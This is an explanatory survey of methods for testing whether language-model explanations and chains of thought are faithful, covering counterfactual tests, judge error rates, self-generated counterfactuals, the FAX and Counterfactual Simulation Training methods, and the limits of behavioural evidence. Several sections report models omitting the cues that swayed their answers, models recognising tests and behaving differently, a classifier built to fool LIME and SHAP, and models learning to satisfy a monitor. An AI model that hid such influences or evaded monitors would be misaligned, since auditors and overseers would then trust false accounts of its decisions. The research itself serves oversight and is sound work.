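| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
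| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

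No test scored significantly above chance in every case. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight scores above 0.5, but only five of them were significantly higher. No test did significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning, but that task has only 200 questions, so a score would have had to reach about 0.57 to be significant.

### What a score of zero means

The word-insertion test gets zeros in this table because the formula counts every tie as a failure. The test can only pass or fail an explanation, so the true and false explanations often get the same result. The 0.5 baseline is also wrong for such a test. A test that passed each explanation at random with probability *q* would pass the true one and fail the false one in *q*(1 − *q*) of pairs, which is never more than 0.25.

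The benchmark's design makes ties almost certain here. Both explanations are for the same model and the same question, so inserting a random adjective flips the decision for both or for neither. If the decision flips, both explanations probably fail, because they were written beforehand and are unlikely to contain that adjective. If it doesn't flip, both pass. The zeros therefore reflect ties rather than false explanations scoring higher.

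Simulatability has a similar problem. The simulator had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations lead to "no". A follow-up such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would have distinguished the two explanations, because they imply different answers to it. The benchmark did not include tests like those of Mayne and colleagues, in which simulators predict answers to changed inputs.

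Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no versions of the four chain-of-thought tests with continuous versions, which measure how much the answer's probability changes. The continuous versions always scored higher. For Qwen, the filler-token test's score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking. They conclude that continuous scores are more diagnostic, but part of the rise comes from the disappearance of ties, which would raise the score to 0.5 even for pure noise. On object counting, the same test's score rose from 0.047 to 0.432, which is still below chance.

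### Whether edited models are a fair standard

The benchmark's results are only as accurate as its labels, and an explanation that matches the edit is true only if the model used the edited fact. In the main experiments, "editing" a model meant putting the new fact in its prompt and telling the model to use it.

This is fairly safe for fact-checking, because a model that normally answers that Rihanna is a singer has to use the new fact to answer no. In the other tasks, the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that ignored the claim about the countertop would still count two fruits, and one that ignored the claim about Genghis Khan's children would still answer yes. The "true" explanation would then be false, and a test that correctly marked it down would lose a point.

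Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring which explanation was more predictable to the edited model. The supposedly true explanation was more predictable nearly every time on fact-checking but less than half the time on analogies, so the analogy scores deserve little weight. Even on fact-checking, this result shows only that the explanation fits the prompt, not that the fact produced the answer.

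They then repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into a model's parameters. The results correlated strongly with the originals, at 0.91 for fact-checking, which they take as a sign that the editing method matters little. But the 0.91 correlation depends on word insertion and simulatability, which score close to zero with both methods. Among the other six rows of the table, the correlation is about −0.37. Filler tokens, the best test on fact-checking when the fact was in the prompt, fell from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT.

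The benchmark gives good reason to doubt any test that nobody has validated on the model and task in question, but it is much weaker evidence that the tests don't work. Paraphrasing did well on a larger, 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring 0.936 on object counting and 0.754 on fact-checking, though only 0.396 on the unreliable analogies.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that the existing tests don't measure faithfulness at all:

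1. An explanation is faithful only if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer.
2. The tests compare a model's outputs on different inputs and never examine that process.
3. A model could produce its answers by one process and its explanations by another, and the two could still agree.
4. Agreement between them therefore shows that the model is self-consistent, not that its explanations are faithful.

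They compare the tester to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours. A consistent story may just mean that the officer hasn't yet asked the question that would expose a contradiction. Their extreme case is a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears. They would prefer a test more like a lie detector, which picks up signs that the suspect can't easily control.

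The third premise is hard to deny, and it limits what passing a test can prove. Failing a test can still show that an explanation is unfaithful, because self-consistency is a necessary condition of faithfulness, as Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say. For example, exchanging the genders reversed GPT-3.5's choice of nurse, so gender affected the choice, whatever the model's internals look like. An explanation that implied gender was irrelevant was therefore wrong.

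Mayne and colleagues in effect reject the first premise. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. Input-output tests do measure faithfulness in this sense. The definition suits a loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but it does not address Parcalabescu and Frank's question, since an explanation could help an observer predict the model's behavior and still misdescribe its computation.

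Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful explanation as one kind of self-consistency and argue that it is worth pursuing as such. A model whose descriptions reliably match its behaviour would be easier to audit. They warn that a model can achieve consistency in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A lender's model that explained every decision with "I considered the whole application" would be consistent but uninformative.

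*RFEval* (2026) requires a model's reasoning to agree with its answer and to have an effect on it. To test for an effect, it inserts a different line of reasoning and checks whether the model's position changes. This catches reasoning that has no influence, though the evidence still comes from the model's outputs.

Another kind of test alters a model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its chain of thought, then checks whether the answer changes. This can only test what the chain of thought mentions, so in the nurse example it could examine the candidates' skills but not their gender. Access to the model's internals would not settle every dispute either. Parcalabescu and Frank admit that it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and those behind its explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

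### When tests disagree

As evidence for their view, Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples of each task. The results for a single model varied enormously. These are the shares of explanations that passed on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 65% | 58% |
| Planted cue | 1% | 100% |
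| Early answering | 53% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, never changed its answer in the five chain-of-thought tests, whatever the tester did. It therefore passed both tests that reward a stable answer and failed all three that reward a change, but none of these scores measures anything about its explanations. Llama 2 7B answered only 23% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, so many of its answers may have changed more or less at random.

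If the tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing, but one of them might still be measuring faithfulness, or they may be detecting different faults. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed a test because they didn't mention a planted cue, and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The chains whose replacement changed the answer had failed one test and passed another. Both results can be correct, because a chain of thought can help produce an answer and still leave out something that influenced it.

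Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined the overlap another way, by training three small models to do better on one test and measuring how their scores on the others changed. Among the four tests that disrupt the chain of thought, training for one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic puzzles. Unrelated tests would have improved together about half the time, so these tests do overlap, but only modestly.

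The link with the unlearning test was closer. Training for that test improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training for one of the disruption tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. This is some evidence that tests of outputs are related to what happens inside a model.

The choice of test also has practical effects. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness scores to pick which of a model's self-explanations to include in its prompt as worked examples. The scores often disagreed about which explanations were most faithful. Choosing by faithfulness helped slightly on average but could raise or lower accuracy depending on the score, the task and the model.

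### Errors by the judge

Many tests use a second language model to decide whether an explanation mentions something, and that model makes mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava compared their second model's judgments about planted cues with their own and found 80% agreement, but the model identified only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

Together, these three figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 explanations:

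| | Judge reports a mention | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Cue really mentioned | 50 | 111 |
| Cue not mentioned | 89 | 750 |

About 16% of the explanations mention the cue, so a judge that never reported a mention would have been right 84% of the time. The actual judge reports mentions in about 14% of explanations, which is misleadingly close to the true rate because its missed mentions and false reports nearly cancel out. It would give almost no help to an auditor who wanted to know whether a particular applicant's explanation was honest. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons using only explanations that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

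Percentage agreement can mislead in the same way when two automatic judges are compared. Young used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two of Young's scoring methods agreed on 56.5% of the responses influenced by a professor's opinion. They would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06. In 883 cases, the phrase search and vote counted an admission where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only 2. Collecting more responses wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the two methods define an admission differently.

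The direction of the difference also depends on the cue. Claude was the more generous judge when the cue was in metadata attached to the question, so no single correction could convert one method's scores into the other's. A published score should come with the judge's exact instructions and preferably its error rates on a hand-checked sample.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the target model treats a test input like any other. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Most of the input variations that LIME and SHAP generate don't resemble real data, so the researchers built a classifier that could spot them. It discriminated by race on real records and used a harmless feature on the artificial ones, so the feature scores pointed to the harmless feature.

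The same trick would work against a counterfactual test. Suppose a lender's program rejects everyone of a certain race, but switches to a rule about income whenever an application looks artificial. A tester takes a rejected applicant with a low income and changes only the race. The program detects the edit, applies the income rule and rejects the application again, so the tester wrongly concludes that race made no difference.

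Recent language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use without anyone building a detector, and this sometimes changes what they do. If a model recognises both the original and the altered input as part of a test, the comparison between them is still valid, but it describes how the model behaves when tested. If it recognises only the altered input, a changed decision may be a reaction to artificial wording, such as "greyish building".

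Mayne and colleagues use real cases, which avoids the traces that editing leaves. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses their datasets. In one of its examples, the counterfactual is another patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes, and neither record looks edited. But several of these datasets have been public since the late 1980s, and a language model may well recognise them as standard test material.

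A tester who has to use synthetic edits can include a dummy edit, in which the generator rewrites the input without changing any relevant fact. If the decision often changes anyway, the rewriting itself is affecting it. This check won't expose a model that detects the test and behaves differently throughout. For that, the tester needs to compare the results with decisions the system made in ordinary use, or mix the altered cases with real ones.

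## Building counterfactual checks into systems and training

In the tests so far, someone or something other than the target model chose the altered inputs. It would be simpler to ask the target model what would have changed its decision. A rejected applicant could ask a lender's model, be told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and know what to aim for. The answer is useful only if the model can predict its own response to an application it has never seen.

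### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then had to rewrite the question to change the model's answer to a specified alternative. The researchers gave the model its rewritten question and called the rewrite valid if the model gave the specified answer.

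In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. Told to make the answer 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22. When it met this version as a new problem, it answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked.)

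Between 42% and 99% of the rewrites were valid on film reviews, depending on the model, but only 0% to 13% were valid on arithmetic problems like this one. The arithmetic task requires an exact number instead of one of two labels, and the models had to answer without showing their working. The low scores on arithmetic may therefore reflect weak arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge.

Validity also depended on whether the earlier exchange was still in the conversation. For one Mistral model, leaving it there raised validity on the arithmetic problems from 0% to 86%, probably because the model was repeating the target number from that exchange. A fair check therefore requires a new conversation.

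A valid counterfactual can still be useless. Almost any lender would approve an applicant who earned £1 million, so saying so reveals nothing about this lender. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured how much bigger each change was than it needed to be. They used three tasks small enough for a model to answer every possible case:

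| Question | Features | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth over $1.5 million? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

Once a model had answered all the cases, the researchers could look up the nearest one with the opposite answer. They measured nearness with Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages the fractions. The excess distance is then

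excess = *d*(original, model's counterfactual) − *d*(original, nearest case with the opposite answer)

Suppose a model values a house at less than $1.5 million. The house has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor, and the model would change its answer if the area reached 3,500 square feet. Areas in the dataset run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance for that change is (1,500 ÷ 9,500) ÷ 4, or about 0.04. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.75, an excess of 0.71 over the smaller change. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 proposed this house in 46% of cases where it had to raise the value above the threshold.

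The researchers first asked seven models for any change that would flip the decision, and then separately for the smallest one.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, average of all models on income | 97% | 36% |
| Valid counterfactuals, o3 | 100% on every task | About 40% |
| o3's excess distance when valid (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
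| Exact smallest change found, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

The models altered the input heavily when free to choose, which reveals little about where the decision boundary lies. When asked for the smallest change, they usually changed the input too little to alter the decision. This second error does more harm, because a patient who is wrongly told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction may believe it and act on it. The small excess distances in the last column cover only the successful attempts, which tended to come from cases already close to the boundary.

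Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures and ruled out random variation. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4% of one Llama model's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure can't explain the strongest models' failures either, since o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. But in 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model, they found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Instructions to make self-predictions step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Standard training, they point out, never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

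These results are compatible with the finding in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that self-explanations help observers predict a model's behavior. If an explanation cites blood pressure, an observer can use it to guess how a large change in blood pressure would affect the prediction. The model may still be unable to identify the reading at which its prediction would change.

In September 2026, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reported that larger models were better at editing inputs to flip their own decisions. Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Asking a model to name its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the human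 evidence but lowered the flip rate, so the explanations looked better but described the model less accurately.

Nobody can list every possible film review, so the study could measure how close each edit stayed to the original but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. On the small tasks, where the smallest change was known, more capable models were not clearly better at finding it. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

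### Running the target model before answering

A system that can run the target model can check a guess instead of trusting it. The lender's software, for example, could check the £45,000 figure before giving it to an applicant. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to prose explanations. In its method, FAX, a language model explains the decisions of a separate target model.

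The targets in the main experiment were three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. One program sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking. The language model first drafts an explanation with the help of SHAP and other tools. FAX then checks the draft:

1. Split it into claims that a test could contradict, such as "it made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron".
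2. Note the evidence for each claim. Any claim that rests only on feature scores or on the language model's general knowledge needs a test.
3. Plan up to three tests per claim. Here, one test is to remove the iron from the state of the game.
4. Run the target model on the edited state and mark the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
5. Keep the corroborated claims, and remove or rewrite the refuted ones. Leave out the inconclusive ones or word them as uncertain.

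To score each explanation, the researchers had the same language model use it to write five predictions of what the target would do in edited states. They then ran the target in those states and counted the correct predictions. They also had a language model rate how informative each explanation was.

| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
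| Tools and a draft, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Tools, a draft and general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Testing the draft's claims more than doubled the score, while asking the language model to reflect on the draft made almost no difference. When Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on identical drafts, FAX, which tests the claims, did better in 34 of 41 situations. The language model rated the unchecked explanations just as informative, so a reader would have had little reason to prefer the accurate ones.

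The size of the gain is less certain. The scoring model bases its predictions on the explanation, and it edits game states with the same tool that FAX uses for its checks. An explanation that reports the results of a few edits will therefore make the results of similar edits easy to predict. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations may face easier tests and suggest adding a fixed set of states. Even with this possible advantage, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The checks also increased the text that the language model had to process from about 14,900 tokens per question to 38,700.

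FAX's rule for refuting a claim can be too strict, because it treats a cited feature as necessary to the decision. For the applicant with both a low income and a past default, it would delete both true reasons unless one of the three tests changed the two features together.

Checking also matters less when the target model behaves as expected. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, while guessing would score 0.50. General knowledge was enough to predict most of what those target models did, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model.

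*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes similar checks for banks. A language model reads an alert about possible money laundering, recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating it, and cites numbered items of evidence. One check looks for a small edit that would change the recommendation, such as removing a link to a high-risk account. Another removes an item that the explanation cites, to see whether the recommendation and the citations change.

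| | Evidence retrieval only | With counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with a valid edit that changes the outcome | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness when cited evidence is removed | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The first row is hard to interpret. A separate validator, either a set of rules or a small scoring model, decides whether an edit changes the outcome, so the figure may describe the validator better than the language model. The system also uses the validator to choose which edits to keep, and that selection alone would raise the figure. The removal test is more relevant because it runs the language model again. If the model still cites a document after it has been removed, the citation did not depend on that document.

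Both results need confirmation. The alerts are synthetic, Torres and colleagues do not name the language models they used, and their paper refers to a section on the counterfactual protocol, but that section is missing.

### Revision by self-critique

Running altered inputs takes time, and a model might be able to correct its explanation just by rereading it. Wang and Atanasova (2025) tested this in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, explained its answer, and then revised the explanation over three rounds of feedback. The feedback was either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that supposedly mattered most. The researchers scored the explanations with the word-insertion test, so lower scores are better.

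| Feedback | Unmentioned insertions |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's written critique | 47.6% |
| Five words chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Five words chosen from the model's attention weights | 36.0% |

(Attention weights are internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each word as it writes.)

The word lists helped most, but they may have helped the models pass the test without making their explanations more accurate. In the earlier example about hating taxes, the two sentences contain nine words in total, counting the added "ardently", so a random list of five would include it 56% of the time. The explanations also grew longer as the failure rate fell. Siegel and colleagues' correlational test, which penalises irrelevant mentions, would help show how much of the improvement is real.

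The written critiques achieved less, even though they led to the longest explanations. Reflection had a negligible effect in the FAX experiment. Together, these results give little support to the idea that a model can find the errors in its explanations without new evidence.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

If ordinary training gives a model no reason to predict its own behaviour, developers could add one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when a simulator can use its written reasoning to predict the model's answer to a changed question. Their main target model was gpt-oss-120b, and every question had two possible answers.

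The method begins with two kinds of question pairs. In a cue pair, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual is the same question without it. Six cues appear in training and six others only in testing. In a general pair, a language model writes a related question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". The method keeps a general pair only if the simulator's own answer to the new question differs from the target model's, so the simulator can't succeed by giving its own answer.

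The target model answers both questions. As in other simulation tests, the simulator then predicts the answer to the counterfactual twice, once with the chain of thought and once without it.

In one case, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and explained that the matter was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would change its answer to match her view. A simulator that reads this explanation can predict that the model would answer yes if she had not given her opinion.

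When the simulator predicts wrongly, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning. For cue pairs in which the cue changed the answer, the copy's instructions are to argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, state that the cue is the reason for changing it, and end with the changed answer. If the cue made no difference, the rewrite must say so. The copy has up to ten attempts to produce reasoning from which the simulator predicts correctly. It nearly always succeeds with cue pairs but only 70% to 80% of the time with general pairs, so for general pairs the method also samples 16 chains of thought per question and keeps any that work.

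Training then makes the good reasoning more likely and the bad reasoning less likely. For a question *x*, the loss to minimise is

*L* = −*R* log *p*(good | *x*) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(bad | *x*) + ε)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a piece of reasoning together with its answer. The first term shrinks as the good reasoning becomes more probable, and the second grows as the bad reasoning does. The tiny number ε keeps the logarithm finite. The weight *R* is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, so these examples count for more. Hase and Potts also train the model on some of its existing answers to the counterfactual questions, to keep those answers stable. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

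### Results of the training

For cue pairs, the simulator acts as a monitor that tries to detect whether a cue changed the answer. The training cues changed only 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on a set of general-knowledge questions, so a monitor that never reported an influence would have an accuracy of 65%. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean instead:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

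A monitor that never reports an influence has a G-mean of zero. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 35 points on the general-knowledge questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor detected 87% of influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better after training, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

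Some of the tests used material that the models had not met in training:

| Target model and test | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, new cues | 35% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science questions | 55% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b, everyday moral questions | 36% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical questions | 25% | 72% |

Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean by only 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Rewarding the best of several samples took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. The chains of thought also grew from 137 words to 187 on average without rewriting, but stayed about the same length with it.

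Training raised the simulator's accuracy on general pairs by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, the chain of thought became more useful to the simulator. In the other two, the simulator improved just as much without reading it, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. Training produced no gain on the general-knowledge questions.

Training also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking one option as incorrect. After training on four such cues, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, while for cues in favor of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. The model learned its training examples perfectly but could not generalize to new questions containing the same cues. With two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so both kinds of cue carry much the same information. Hase and Potts suggest that the model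 struggles with the negative wording, which language models have long handled badly.

Another experiment may help explain the small gain on general pairs. Hase and Potts put the cue in the counterfactual question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model could not know which cue was coming, and it discussed one at random in its reasoning. A chain of thought can't cover every change a tester might make, and training can't teach a model which change to expect.

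### When the test becomes the target

A test score means less after a developer has trained a model to raise it. The rewriting instructions tell the model what an admission should look like, so the trained model might have learned only to produce one whenever a question contains a conspicuous hint. But its low rate of false alarms shows that it usually distinguishes the cues that changed its answer from those that did not.

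Training may have taught the model to report an influence that was already there, or it may have taught it a new way to decide, in which it first works out its own answer and then chooses whether to follow the hint. In the second case, the explanation would be true because the decision process had changed to fit it. One trained model worked out that a hidden note about gravity was physically wrong, wrote that it had to follow the note anyway, and gave the wrong answer. An auditor would welcome that transparency in either case. But if the model had only learned a routine for handling hints, there would be no reason to expect it to report that an applicant's religion had influenced its decision.

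The weight *R* can also change the model's behaviour for the worse. Reasoning can correct the simulator only where the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Giving these examples extra weight therefore teaches the model both to follow the cue and to admit following it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence. A developer who looked only at the monitor's score could miss this, so the rate at which cues change answers should appear beside the score.

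The held-out tests, which used new cues and datasets, give good evidence that the models did not simply memorise phrases about particular hints, but less evidence about other influences, because every new cue was still a hint about the answer. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cue pairs and general pairs. Sun and colleagues had earlier found only modest overlap when they trained small models on one faithfulness test and measured the others.

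A more demanding check would use natural influences that played no part in the training. A tester could run Arcuschin and colleagues' search on loan applications before and after the training, and record both how much religion affects the decisions and how often the reasoning cites it. If the effect stays the same and the citations rise, the model has become better at reporting that influence. If the effect disappears, the model has become fairer, but the result doesn't show whether it has become more honest. If both rise, the training has made the model more open about the bias but also more biased.

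The held-out test should also use a new simulator. Hase and Potts used only language models as simulators, and a target model could learn phrasing that suits one of them without being any clearer to a person. Having people predict the trained model's answers would reveal this. The developer also must not use the held-out results to choose which version of the model to release, since picking the version with the best score is a way of training on the test.

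## What a passed test entitles one to claim

Suppose a lender's explanations pass every test on cases not used in training, and the lender wants to tell its customers that its decisions are explainable. "Explainable" can mean several things, and passing the tests supports only some of them.

### Why a test is better evidence than approval

The argument for trusting tests over people's approval has four premises:

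1. An explanation of one decision implies how the system would decide certain other cases.
2. If the explanation is false, the system will decide some of those cases differently.
3. A tester can run the system on those cases and see what it decides.
4. People who approve of an explanation judge only its text, and would approve of the same text whatever the system did in the other cases.

If all four hold, passing the test is evidence that the explanation is true and people's approval of it is not, because only the test result depends on whether the explanation is true.

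Premise 1 excludes vague explanations such as "We considered your whole application", which can't fail a test and so gain nothing by passing one.

Premise 2 holds only if the tester picks cases that a false explanation would probably fail. Suppose half of a lender's explanations are true, and true ones pass a test 95% of the time. If false ones pass 30% of the time, an explanation that passes has a 76% chance of being true. If false ones pass 90% of the time, the chance is 51%, barely more than the 50% before the test.

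Premise 4 is a little too strong, because on everyday questions a reason people approve of may well be the model's real reason. But nobody can tell how often without running the model. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between an explanation's plausibility and how well it predicted the model's answers.

### Three claims of rising strength

Imagine that the lender tells an applicant, "We refused you because your debts exceed 40% of your income." It could be making any of these claims:

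| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Applications almost identical to this one would get the decisions that the explanation implies | Tests on close variants of this application |
| Range | The lender's explanations imply the right decisions across a stated population, such as this year's personal loan applicants | Tests on a random sample of that population |
| Process | The system calculated the debt ratio, compared it with 40% and refused because of the result | Examination of the system's internal computation |

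A tester can sometimes check the local claim completely. If an application has 20 features and each has one alternative value, there are 20 ways to change one feature and 190 ways to change two. Running all 210 variants leaves no statistical uncertainty about these changes, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same input. But the result covers only this applicant. The range claim is more useful to the next applicant, but testers usually have to check it on a sample because the full population is too large.

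Input-output tests can refute the process claim. If changing the debt ratio never changes the decision, whatever the other features are, the system isn't using the ratio to decide. But the tests can't prove the claim, because a different process might produce the same decisions.

### Two ways to add

Two programs add pairs of two-digit numbers. One uses the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 if necessary and then adding the tens. To add 36 and 58, the other rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5, looks up 35 + 60 in a stored table and gets 95. It works out separately that the answer must end in 4, then picks the closest number to 95 that does, which is 94. The estimate is never wrong by more than 4, so this method always gives the right answer without carrying.

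Both programs output the same explanation: "I added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens." A tester could run all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the explanation would predict every answer from both programs. Yet it is false for the second program, and no further testing on two-digit numbers could reveal that. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false in much the same way.

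*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of chains of thought by how a tester could detect them. Altered inputs can expose a model that follows a hint and invents other reasons for its answer. A careful reader can spot a silent correction without running the model, for instance when it calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13. Barez and colleagues say that testers need access to the model's internals to detect the third kind, in which a coherent explanation hides a shortcut such as a memorised pattern.

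Testing can expose some shortcuts because they stop working on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a program that looks up sums in a table covering only two-digit numbers will fail when asked to add 136 and 158. A shortcut is impossible to detect from outside only if it gives the same outputs as the stated method on every available input.

### Is behaviour enough?

If two programs make identical decisions, an applicant who wants to know what would get the loan approved has no reason to prefer one over the other. Mayne and colleagues defend their behavioural definition of faithfulness on similar grounds. They compare a self-explanation to the simple stand-in models that LIME fits, which are judged by how well they predict a complicated model's behaviour near a given input. They think explanations are useful to people mainly because they help people make such predictions.

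The evaluation organisation METR takes a similar position on safety. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR considers consistent faithfulness a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not require.

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this argument. A model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can still use it to check whether the diagnosis is right. They object that such explanations encourage too much trust and can hide systematic errors. For example, the next patient might resemble the old cases but have a different disease.

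They argue that testing the process claim properly requires internal interventions. A researcher finds the internal activity that corresponds to a step in the explanation, alters it while keeping the input the same, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Deleting the carried 1 in the schoolbook program should lower the answer by 10, but the other program has no carried 1 to delete.

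This is much harder in a language model. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention may change more than the researcher intended, that the most detailed methods scale poorly, and that many less demanding ones find only correlations. Models can also reach the same answer in more than one way. When researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12. As with the applicant who had two faults, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the deleted step was irrelevant.

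The process claim needs even more care when a system doesn't use a chain of thought to decide. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that any chain of thought generated for such a system plays no role in its decisions. Training the system to report its internal states accurately would bring back the original problem, because those reports would also need to be checked.

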